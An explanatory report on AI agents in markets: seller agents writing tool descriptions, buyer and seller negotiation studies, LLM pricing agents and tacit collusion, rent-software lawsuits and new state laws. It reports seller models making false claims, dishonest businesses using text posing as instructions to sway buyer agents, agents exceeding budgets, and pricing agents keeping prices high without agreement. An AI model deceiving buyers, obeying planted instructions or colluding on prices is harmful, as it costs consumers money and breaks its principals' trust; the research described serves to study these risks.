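Under four of the five seller models, buyers did about as well as they had with the vendors' descriptions, or better. Their final success rate was higher in 11 of those 16 markets. The new descriptions named more of the fields that each tool returns, which helped buyers match tools to questions. Although they contained some false claims, the AI-written descriptions mostly improved the information buyers had in these markets.

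The best tool's share still fell by at least ten percentage points in seven of the ten combinations of platform and seller model. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the seller on Amazon, Claude Code chose the best tool 90% of the time, but Codex chose it only 8% of the time. Codex's success rate fell from 89% to 83%, the share of questions that the second-best tool can answer. A vendor with the best product can therefore lose nearly all of one agent's business with little effect on that agent's users.

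In the Gemini markets, sellers copied the most popular descriptions and the wording converged. In one Amazon round, six tools opened with the same sentence as the product scraper they had copied. Buyers then chose the first tool in the list for 61% to 79% of questions, compared with 8% to 25% in the other markets. Because the researchers shuffled the list for every question, this was close to choosing at random. Success on Amazon fell from about 89% to about 30%. Between a quarter and two fifths of the choices went to tools that could answer fewer than one question in ten.

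The sellers' instructions made a large difference to Claude Code but almost none to GPT-5.6 Sol. In shorter reruns on Amazon, Claude Code's success rate was 94% when the researchers added a sentence telling the Gemini sellers to describe only what their tool returned, compared with 41% over the same rounds with the ordinary instructions. It was 30% when they instead told the sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected.

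### Why costless claims stop informing anyone

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that are free to make and that the listener can't check before acting on them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such claims can be informative only to the extent that the speaker and the listener want similar things. A seller wants to be chosen whether or not its tool works, so any claim that would help sell a good tool would also help sell a useless one.

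How much a claim should change a buyer's mind depends on how much more often capable sellers make it:

$$\frac{P(\text{capable}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{not capable}\mid\text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{capable})}{P(\text{not capable})}\times\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{capable})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{not capable})}$$

Suppose two tools out of ten return a product's bestseller rank. If only those two claim to return it, a buyer can rely on the claim. If four of the other eight also claim it, the chance that a tool making the claim returns the rank is one in three. If all ten claim it, the chance is one in five, the same as for a tool picked at random, so the buyer has learned nothing from reading the descriptions.

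In 1970, George Akerlof used the market for used cars, in which a bad car is a "lemon", to show what can happen when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half of all office chairs are good and worth $240 to a buyer, and half are bad and worth $100. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $170. If a good chair costs $190 to make, its maker loses money on every sale and stops selling. Buyers then expect only bad chairs and offer no more than $100. Good chairs are no longer sold, even though a buyer who could recognise one would pay up to $240 for it, $50 more than it costs to make.

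Buyers in the Gemini markets could no longer recognise quality, and the best tool earned little from being better, as in the first half of this account. The second half, in which good sellers leave the market, could not happen because all tools cost the same and no seller could exit.

The theory also predicts more exaggeration than occurred. All the sellers had the same incentive to exaggerate, and exaggeration was profitable, yet four of the five models mostly kept to their evidence, although nothing in the market made them do so. Buyers were relying on behaviour that the sellers' models had learned in training, and a vendor could change that behaviour by replacing the model or changing its instructions.

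False claims also do different kinds of damage. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) uses a simulated shop in which honest trade benefits both sides, even when the product is low quality. A buyer who pays the high-quality price for a low-quality product loses $4, but the seller gains from the lie, so the lie only moves money from buyer to seller. In the tool markets, buyers who chose badly went without an answer that another tool on the same list could usually have given them, and nobody gained from that loss.

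### Would reputation and memory help?

*Toolflation* leaves out much of what protects buyers in ordinary markets. The researchers held prices equal, so sellers could not offer weak tools for less or charge more for good ones, though price competition has its own problems when agents set the prices. Buyers saw no reviews or vendor names, had no memory of earlier questions and could not switch tools after a failure. Sellers carried nothing over from earlier rounds except the latest selection counts. Every seller in a market also used the same model, which probably made them more likely to imitate one another than sellers using different models would have been.

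Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, found little sign that buyers do better when they remember being cheated. GPT-5.1 played both buyers and sellers in a market for credence goods, which are services where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, such as car repair. Four sellers set prices, and four buyers each chose a seller or stayed out. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. A dishonest seller could give too little treatment, give too much, or charge for the expensive one after giving the cheap one.

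When the market ran only once, most of the market broke down unless the rules required sellers to fix the problem. Over sixteen rounds, sellers cut their prices and most buyers took part, but the fraud continued. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects on honesty, whereas reputation helps more reliably in experiments with people.

The buyer agents seem to have made a mistake by entering whenever prices were low enough and ignoring how much the seller earned on each treatment. Suppose a seller charges 3 for a treatment that costs it 2, and 7 for one that costs it 6. It earns 1 either way, so if the buyer can see which treatment was used, the seller has no reason to give the wrong one. If one treatment earns more than the other, the seller has a reason to recommend it whatever the problem is. Instructing the sellers to care about other participants'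 earnings reduced fraud far more than reputation did. The added sentence about accuracy had a similar effect in the tool markets.

Reviews may still be useful to agents despite this result, because each buyer saw only its own history with a seller, whereas a shopping site pools the experience of thousands of customers.

Repeated contact can also spread bad conduct. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Petersson and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents running competing vending businesses in twenty simulations, each covering a simulated year. The study's classifier labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. Receiving such an email multiplied the odds of a misaligned reply by 1.65, and running low on stock had nearly as large an effect (1.58).

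Results from simulated markets need careful interpretation. In *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), a strong result in favour of a protective rule depended largely on the software around the agents. The evidence for the collapse in the tool markets is stronger, because it happened on both platforms and with both buyer agents, and three separate runs of one Amazon market ended with success rates of 26%, 33% and 34%. But the collapse happened with only one seller model.

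### When agents can ask questions

A buyer's agent that can question sellers doesn't have to rely on their descriptions. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where agents can ask such questions. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers deal with agents for 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. If a customer wants a certain dish at a place with outdoor seating and live music, the customer's agent searches for restaurants, asks about prices and amenities, receives offers and pays for one.

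The customer's benefit from a purchase, in dollars, is

$$U = V \times F - P$$

*P* is the price paid. *F* is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. *V* is the value to the customer of a complete order, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, a complete order at $18 leaves the customer $22 better off. If the customer asked for live music and the restaurant has none, an $18 order leaves them $18 worse off. The researchers added up these gains and losses across all customers.

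GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total when the software handed each agent the three businesses that best matched the request. Every model did worse with ordinary search, in which agents wrote their own queries and received ten results per page. The leading models still did better than a customer who bought from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, because asking about amenities helped them avoid some useless orders.

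When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to a hundred, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted far more but did not do better as a result.

A likely reason is that agents tended to accept the first offer they received. Out of three offers, they chose the first between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold, but in the mildest case the ratio was 4.5, with GPT-4.1 choosing the first contractor to make an offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Taking the first offer does no harm if the offers are equally good, but if an agent has contacted a few unsuitable restaurants,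 one of them may well answer first. A business in such a market could gain more by answering faster than by improving what it sells.

The same leading models showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of the search results, so favouring early offers is a separate problem from favouring businesses listed first. A marketplace could presumably reduce the preference for early offers by holding all offers back until a deadline.

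Bansal and colleagues also tested whether a dishonest business could win more orders by changing its description. They tried invented awards, made-up customer reviews, alarming claims about competitors, and text posing as instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attempts, though Gemini sometimes followed the more forceful false instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and often sent all their payments to the dishonest business when given the false instructions.

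That result is less reassuring than it looks, because Bansal and colleagues studied a static market in which descriptions never changed and nobody learned from past sales. In the tool markets, sellers swayed current models without crude tricks, by repeatedly rewriting ordinary product descriptions based on what sold.

### When there is nothing to lie about

Markets of agents can also work badly even when nobody can deceive anyone. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers each had a maximum price and eleven sellers each had a minimum, all between $0.75 and $3.25. They posted offers for an unnamed good, and a trade took place whenever a buyer's offer met a seller's. Supply equals demand at $2.00, with six trades. Smith's human traders got close to that within five rounds,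 although none knew anyone else's limit.

The table shows the fifth round. Price dispersion measures how far trade prices were from $2.00, as a percentage of that price. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price dispersion | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not given |
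| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers by one cent at a time without ever agreeing on a price. Each was instructed to get the best price for itself, and many ended up with no deal. The smallest model did best, but Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size and say that would take a separate study. Each round also stopped after 300 turns, so the agents might have made more trades with more time.

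### Bargaining between unequal agents

When two agents reach a deal, the stronger one may get more of the benefit. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents were given the retail price, but only the seller was given the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer was given its budget.

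Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of a weak agent by having DeepSeek-R1 negotiate for both buyer and seller, then replacing it on one side with a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than in the DeepSeek-R1 baseline, and weaker sellers received 6.9% to 14.1% less. These percentages come from only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and they mostly reflect houses, since the average payment was over $1.4 million. They are also percentages of the price, so a seller who receives 14% less may lose most of the profit.

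Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over its budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. Some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller their budget when asked. Larger budgets also made buyers settle sooner, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. A user who tells an agent to spend "up to $250" on a chair may therefore pay more for it.

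The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's in these negotiations, perhaps because the haggling started from the retail price and the seller had something to concede. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, found a much more extreme version of this pattern. In 1,049 games among fifteen agents, one agent held $100 and had instructions to keep as much as it could, while the other asked for money for a good cause. The identity of the agent holding the money explained 47% of the variation in how much it gave, while the identity of the agent asking explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

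Agents that refused the opening request usually lost little. Training could make agents more or less likely to refuse. When Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant persuades someone, the model went from giving away 12% of its money to giving away 84%. The dialogues contained almost no refusals. A firm that trains an agent to sell might therefore find it far too generous when customers' agents ask for refunds. But the game involves requests for a gift with nothing offered in return, unlike most commerce.

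A more capable or better-informed agent doesn't always get its side a better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that in supply-chain negotiations, using a stronger model as the buyer did not necessarily improve the buyer's deal, because stronger models tended towards balanced agreements. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood it but did not reliably use it to get more for themselves, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreements.

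### Real people and real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real people's belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents then spent a week posting listings and haggling in the company's Slack, without anyone approving the deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods that included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, and the employees met to exchange them.

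Anthropic also ran the market three more times without exchanging any goods. In two of these runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model at the time, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same person for $38. Opus opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65, while Haiku opened at $40 and sold it for $35. This fits what Cosentino and colleagues found about opening offers.

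Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Sellers who gave that instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews.

The study has some weaknesses. The participants were volunteers who work for the company that makes both models, and that company gains if people believe a better model earns back its cost. The price comparison also covers only items that sold at least twice, and Opus agents may have been better at finding promising deals in the first place. But the items and the owners' preferences were real, which is rare in this research.

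People could not tell that they had the weaker agent. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

This is a problem for one of the safeguards that Floridi and colleagues hope for, because people challenge an agent's decision only if they notice something wrong with it. One participant, collecting his purchases, found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. He could see that mistake at once, but the owner of a bike that sells for $38 usually can't know that another agent would have got $65.

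## Can firms' pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement?

Most shops post prices instead of haggling, and adjust them after watching what competitors charge. Many leave this work to software. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, cite a survey of more than 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Competition regulators worry that such software could settle on high prices without any agreement between firms. Economists call this tacit collusion, or algorithmic collusion when software arrives at it by itself. Unlike an exaggerated product claim, a high price is true and visible, so a buyer's agent can't protect its user by reading more carefully. Comparing shops doesn't help either if they all charge too much.

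### Why a shop might not cut its price

Suppose two shops sell similar office chairs, which cost them $150 each. Each week, a shop sells 300 chairs, minus two for each dollar of its own price, plus one for each dollar of its rival's price. If both charge $200, each sells 100 chairs and earns $5,000. The table shows each shop's weekly profit at two possible prices.

| | Shop B charges $200 | Shop B charges $225 |
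|---|---|---|
| Shop A charges $200 | A earns $5,000, B earns $5,000 | A earns $6,250, B earns $3,750 |
| Shop A charges $225 | A earns $3,750, B earns $6,250 | A earns $5,625, B earns $5,625 |

The competitive price is $200. When one shop charges that, the other can't earn more by charging a different price. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. The monopoly price is $225, which is what a single owner of both shops would charge.

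If the shops competed only once, $225 would not last, because either could earn an extra $625 by dropping to $200. But they compete every week. If shop A cuts its price to $200, shop B's software detects the cut and also charges $200 the following week. Each shop then earns $625 a week less than it did before the cut. If both charge $200 for two weeks before returning to $225, shop A loses $1,250 after gaining $625, which leaves it $625 worse off. If each shop's software has learned this from experience, or can work it out, both will keep the price at $225 without ever exchanging a message.

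This works only if each shop can see the other's price, can respond quickly and cares about later profits. Online shops easily meet the first two conditions. Advocates of agentic AI optimisation recommend that shops publish live prices in structured data, which makes the prices easier to track for competitors' agents as well as buyers' agents.

### Measuring how far prices have risen

Calvano and colleagues measure collusion with an index they call the profit gain:

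$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

Here *π̄* is the average profit per firm, *π* marked *N* is the profit at the competitive price, and *π* marked *M* is the profit at the monopoly price. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion.

If both chair shops charge $215, each sells 85 chairs and earns $5,525. The index is (5,525 − 5,000) ÷ (5,625 − 5,000), or 0.84. The price has risen only 60% of the way from $200 to $225, but the shops already have most of the extra profit because profit changes little near the monopoly price. The index can therefore be high even when each buyer loses fairly little, in this case $15 a chair.

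### Learning by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues used an older kind of AI called Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each situation. In their simulated market, the situation was the pair of prices that two firms had charged in the previous period, and the action was one of 15 possible prices. This gave a table of 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375, entries. After each period the program updated one of them:

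$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

- *s* is the pair of previous prices, *a* is the price the program has just charged, and *π* is the profit it earned.
- *α* sets how much a new result changes the old entry.
- *s′* is the new pair of prices, and *δ*, which was 0.95 in the main experiment, is the weight on future profit.

The last term makes collusion possible because it adds the value of the situation that a price leads to. If price wars tend to follow price cuts, the entry for cutting falls even though the cut itself was profitable. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to those with the highest entries. They had no information about demand or each other.

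Across a wide range of settings, the two programs had a profit gain of 70% to 90%. To find out why neither undercut the other, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other program responded by cutting its own price by about 13% from a typical starting price of 1.78, with costs of 1. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases.

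High prices alone would have been weaker evidence of collusion, since badly trained software may also overcharge. But when Calvano and colleagues programmed the software to give future profits much less weight, which weakens the threat of a price war, the profit gain fell to 16%. Most of that 16% could have come from the limited set of prices available.

One objection is that the programs learn very slowly. In one typical setting, they needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms could train their software in simulations first. But training transfers poorly. When they paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% before recovering.

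### Language models that set prices

A language model can set prices without such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in the same simulated market, with two firms, in runs of 300 periods. In each period, each agent read both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. It then wrote new notes and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise the user's long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion or price wars, or that the competitor was also software, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

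The experiment compared two versions of the agent's instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated that profit was the main goal and told the agent not to undermine it. The second invited riskier experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both versions produced prices above the competitive level of 1.47. Prices were much higher with the first version, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits came close to the maximum. With the second, the average price was 1.69 and the profit gain, calculated from the published profits, was about 55%.

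A shop owner could write either version without thinking about competitors. Agents with the profit version agreed, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so the difference doesn't come from missing information. Fish and colleagues also told agents that early profit is better than late profit, which in theory should make a price cut more attractive. The average price stayed at about 1.69, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often.

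These notes had a small causal effect on prices. The researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, which raised prices by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Replacing the notes with a recommendation to undercut lowered prices by about the same amount.

The evidence that agents punish each other is weaker than in the Q-learning study. In runs with the profit version, when one agent's price was 0.10 lower, the other's next price was only about 0.01 lower. Such a small response may not make undercutting unprofitable. Prices above the monopoly level are also a mistake, since both firms would earn more by charging less. When Fish and colleagues gave the two firms different versions, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the firm with the undercutting version earned more than its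 rival. Some of what looks like collusion may therefore be poor pricing that a better competitor could exploit. Buyers pay more either way, but high prices that result from mistakes are less likely to last.

GPT-5.2, a newer model, also set high prices when Fish and colleagues reran the profit version in February 2026. The average price was 1.79, or 22% above the competitive level. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, a profit gain of 43%. GPT-4 had come much closer to the maximum with the same instructions. Fish and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models showed the same tendency, to varying degrees, in their later work.

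Firms can also avoid competing by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models sold several goods and came to specialise in different ones without communicating. It also cites work by Affonso on buyers' agents with predictable biases, such as a preference for certain positions on a page. A platform and its sellers can each learn to exploit those biases in ways that reinforce each other, which harms consumers even without an agreement.

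### Evidence from petrol stations

Simulations can't show whether any of this happens in real markets. The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices. Because stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, they used adoption by the stations' headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

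In their 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues report that margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had merely been better at predicting demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. In their 2020 working paper, they looked at places with exactly two stations. Margins there didn't change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. That figure is an early estimate, and the percentage increase in the price drivers paid would have been much smaller, because the margin is only part of the price.

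The pattern is what tacit collusion would produce, but the researchers couldn't see how the software set prices. Two programs might have learned to avoid price wars, or they might have followed a simple rule such as matching the price at the station across the road. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, also discuss "hub-and-spoke" collusion, in which one software supplier is the hub and the firms that use its product are the spokes, which would be closer to an ordinary cartel. The result shows that automated pricing can weaken competition, but not that today's agents do, because none of this software was a language model.

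### How fragile is it?

Collusion usually gets harder as the number of firms grows, because each firm has more rivals to watch and more customers to win by undercutting them. Calvano and colleagues varied the number of firms using Q-learning agents, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) did the same with language models that give weight to future profits. The two columns measure different things, so only the trends are comparable.

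| Number of firms | Q-learning: profit gain | Language models: price above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 22% |
| 3 | 64% | 36% |
| 4 | 56% | 11% |
| 5 | not given | 3% |

Language models charged even more with three firms than with two, though they took longer to settle. With five firms, the effect had almost disappeared. This is reassuring for buyers in a marketplace with dozens of competing chair makers, but less so for a buyer who wants a particular chair that only two shops stock.

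Differences between the agents can also lower prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prices were lower when one agent was less patient than the other. When a language model faced a Q-learning program, both moved towards competitive prices because the program couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to keep prices up. Real firms use many kinds of pricing software, so such mismatches may be common, but they will become rarer if shops replace that software with agents built on the same few language models.

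Real markets are also more complicated than simulated ones. When Calvano and colleagues let a competitor enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60% and price cuts were often profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion and Price Discrimination* (2024) finds that pricing algorithms collude less when they use too much data, including data irrelevant to profits. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated market leaves out many real complications. The experiments give most cause for concern about markets where two or three sellers use similar software and can see each other's prices. The German petrol stations with one local rival fit that description well.

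### Why competition law fits badly

Competition law mostly prohibits agreements between competitors, not high prices as such, and a firm may usually consider a competitor's posted price when it sets its own. Banning this would also stop firms from undercutting each other, which competition depends on. Calvano and colleagues add that authorities have tolerated tacit collusion partly because they thought it would be extremely difficult for people to achieve. Software may make it easier, but that doesn't clarify what a court should order a firm to do instead.

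If the agents of the two chair shops both settled on $225, investigators would find no meeting or message, and perhaps no employee who knew why the price was so high. The owners may even have tried to be careful. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no. Officials have signalled that ignorance won't be much of an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But a firm can have a poor compliance programme without breaking the law, and under current law someone would still have to prove an agreement.

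Calvano and colleagues say that investigators could obtain a firm's pricing software and test it in a simulated market, which they could never do with a sales manager. Testing a language model would be harder, because changing the model or a sentence in its instructions can alter prices a good deal. Investigators would need the exact instructions, model version and notes that the firm used at the time.

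### The rent-software cases

The largest American cases instead involve many landlords using the same company's software. In late 2022 and early 2023, tenants filed lawsuits against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents, and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers. The tenants alleged that the software enabled landlords to collude to raise rents. This is a claim of hub-and-spoke collusion, so it fits existing law better than a claim about two agents that only watch each other's prices.

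A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements in the combined RealPage case, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The settlements total $359,925,000, and the defendants will also change their business practices, according to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group). The defendants deny wrongdoing. Because the parties settled, the court never decided whether using shared pricing software amounted to price-fixing, so the case will give little guidance to the next court that hears a similar one.

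Landlords have also settled with governments. In a separate federal lawsuit in North Carolina, LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* reports that the property manager Willow Bridge later settled with the Justice Department in the same lawsuit.

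### New laws in New York and California

A New York law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2025 restricts landlords' use of software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends rents. Another New York law requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. It would not require disclosure from a shop that charges everyone the same inflated price.

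The California Legislature's *AB 325* took effect in 2026 and covers all markets. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. The law makes it illegal to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce another firm into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. It doesn't define "coerce", so the courts will have to (Morgan Lewis, *California clarifies antitrust pleading standard*, 2025).

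An earlier draft would have gone further by banning any pricing algorithm that used, or had been trained on, competitors' nonpublic data, whether or not anyone had conspired (California Legislature, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Algorithmic Pricing Restrictions Pass California Legislature* (2025) reports that the bill's author, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, narrowed it to avoid covering typical business practices. Mondaq's *California passes broad limits on common pricing algorithms* argues that the final version may add little to existing law, because it still requires a conspiracy or coercion.

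The more important change may be to court procedure. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, courts applying federal law have often dismissed algorithmic pricing cases early because the complaints didn't contain enough evidence of an agreement. The law firm Pillsbury explains that, under AB 325, a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. More cases should therefore reach the stage where plaintiffs can demand internal documents, including the instructions a firm gave its pricing agent. A companion law, SB 763, raised the penalties.

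Even so, AB 325 would probably not apply to the two chair shops. If both used the same language model to track each other's prices, a court might well call the model a common pricing algorithm, but neither shop conspired with or coerced the other. The abandoned draft wouldn't have applied either if the agents relied only on posted prices, because those are public.

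## Who gains when agents do the shopping?

Pricing agents may keep prices high, but agents that shop for consumers could push them down. An agent buying an office chair could compare fifty shops, where a person might compare five. If most buyers had such an agent, a shop that overcharged would soon lose its customers. Agents still place very few orders, so most research on this question uses economic models and simulations.

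### The case for shoppers gaining

*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that the effort of searching and switching protects sellers from competition. It gives the example of a woman who would like a new tax preparer but doesn't want to explain her finances again. Her current preparer can therefore charge a little more than a rival.

Another premise is that agents can do this work at very low cost. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) builds on the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that the costs of using a market, such as learning prices and negotiating terms, shape how firms are organised. An agent can request many quotes at once and keep negotiating for months because it uses computing power rather than a person's time.

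The argument also depends on agents choosing better than people do. Shahidi and colleagues point to phone contracts, where many customers pick a plan that doesn't suit their usage and the companies profit from the mismatch. An agent that estimated the bill under each plan would end that source of profit.

Finally, sellers have to respond by cutting prices or improving their products. Rothschild and colleagues extend this argument to platforms such as Amazon and Expedia, which charge sellers fees for access to buyers. If agents could deal with any shop directly, platforms would have to compete harder and earn less, although buyers might still want them for insurance or help with disputes.

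Searching clearly takes effort, and software can do it cheaply. It is less certain that agents choose well, since some take the first acceptable offer no matter how many they could compare. How sellers will respond is the least certain. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between shops, but it largely didn't. Shahidi and colleagues suggest this was partly because people's time became more valuable, which would not affect an agent. But they note that easier search can raise prices when products differ. A buyer who finds a chair that fits perfectly is less tempted by cheaper ones, so its maker can charge more.

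### When an AI draws up a shortlist

Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model a market with three products of different quality. A platform sells two of them for a commission, and the third is available only elsewhere. Without AI, shoppers consider only the platform's two products. With AI, they can get any of the three, through either an assistant or an agent. The assistant recommends two products, and the shopper chooses between them. The agent picks one product, which the shopper can only accept or reject.

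The model is generous to the AI. Both versions know exactly how much each shopper will pay for quality, and both rank products by their true value to the shopper, ignoring the platform's revenue. People are less reliable. When they compare two products, they give too much weight to whichever differs more in proportion, the price or the quality. In the model's equilibria this is always the price, so a shopper's true benefit *u* differs from the benefit *ũ* that guides the choice:

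$$u = \theta q - p, \qquad \tilde{u} = \delta\,\theta q - p$$

Here *q* is quality, *p* is price, *θ* is how much the shopper will pay for each unit of quality, and *δ* is a number between 0.5 and 1. The lower *δ* is, the more the shopper undervalues quality.

An assistant can leave such a shopper worse off even if its ranking is perfect. Suppose *δ* is 0.7 and the prices are as follows.

| | Worth to the shopper | Price without AI | Price with an assistant |
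|---|---|---|---|
| Premium chair | $400 | $240 | $230 |
| Middle chair | $340 | not considered | $185 |
| Basic chair | $200 | $110 | $100 |

Without AI, the premium chair's benefit appears to the shopper to be 0.7 × 400 − 240, or $40, and the basic chair's $30. The shopper buys the premium chair, and the true benefit is $160. With AI, the assistant recommends the premium chair first, with a true benefit of $170, and the middle chair second, with $155. But the premium chair's benefit now appears to the shopper to be $50 and the middle chair's $53, so the shopper buys the middle chair and is $5 worse off than without AI. Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox.

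These losses fall on individual shoppers, but shoppers as a group can still gain. If the platform sells the best and worst products, an assistant lowers both prices and benefits shoppers overall. The platform and both of its sellers lose profit.

If the platform sells the two better products, an assistant can raise prices instead. The middle chair appears beside the premium chair for some shoppers and beside the basic chair for others, but its maker can charge only one price. With a lower price, the maker would attract bargain hunters but earn less from everyone else, so it may give up on the bargain hunters and charge more. The premium maker then faces less competition and can charge more too.

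### When an agent decides

An agent avoids the alignment paradox because the shopper no longer compares products. But sellers adjust their prices in response, and shoppers' tendency to undervalue quality had been keeping those prices down. If people hardly notice that one chair is better than another, the makers have to compete on price. An agent accounts for the full difference in quality, so the makers are under less pressure to keep prices low.

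How much an agent harms shoppers depends on how biased they were before they had one. Suppose the three products have qualities of 100, 90 and 50, and the platform sells the top two. If shoppers without an agent give quality 70% of its proper weight, the formulas of Guo and colleagues imply that an agent raises the price of the best product by 39% and that of the middle one by 27%. Shoppers as a whole lose. If shoppers already weighed quality correctly, the agent would lower these prices by 2% and 11%.

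The table shows who can gain compared with having no AI, if the platform sells the same two products in both cases.

| Products the platform sells | With an assistant | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | Shoppers gain and the platform loses | Both, either or neither can gain |
| Best and middle | Both or either can gain | Either can gain, but not both, and both can lose |

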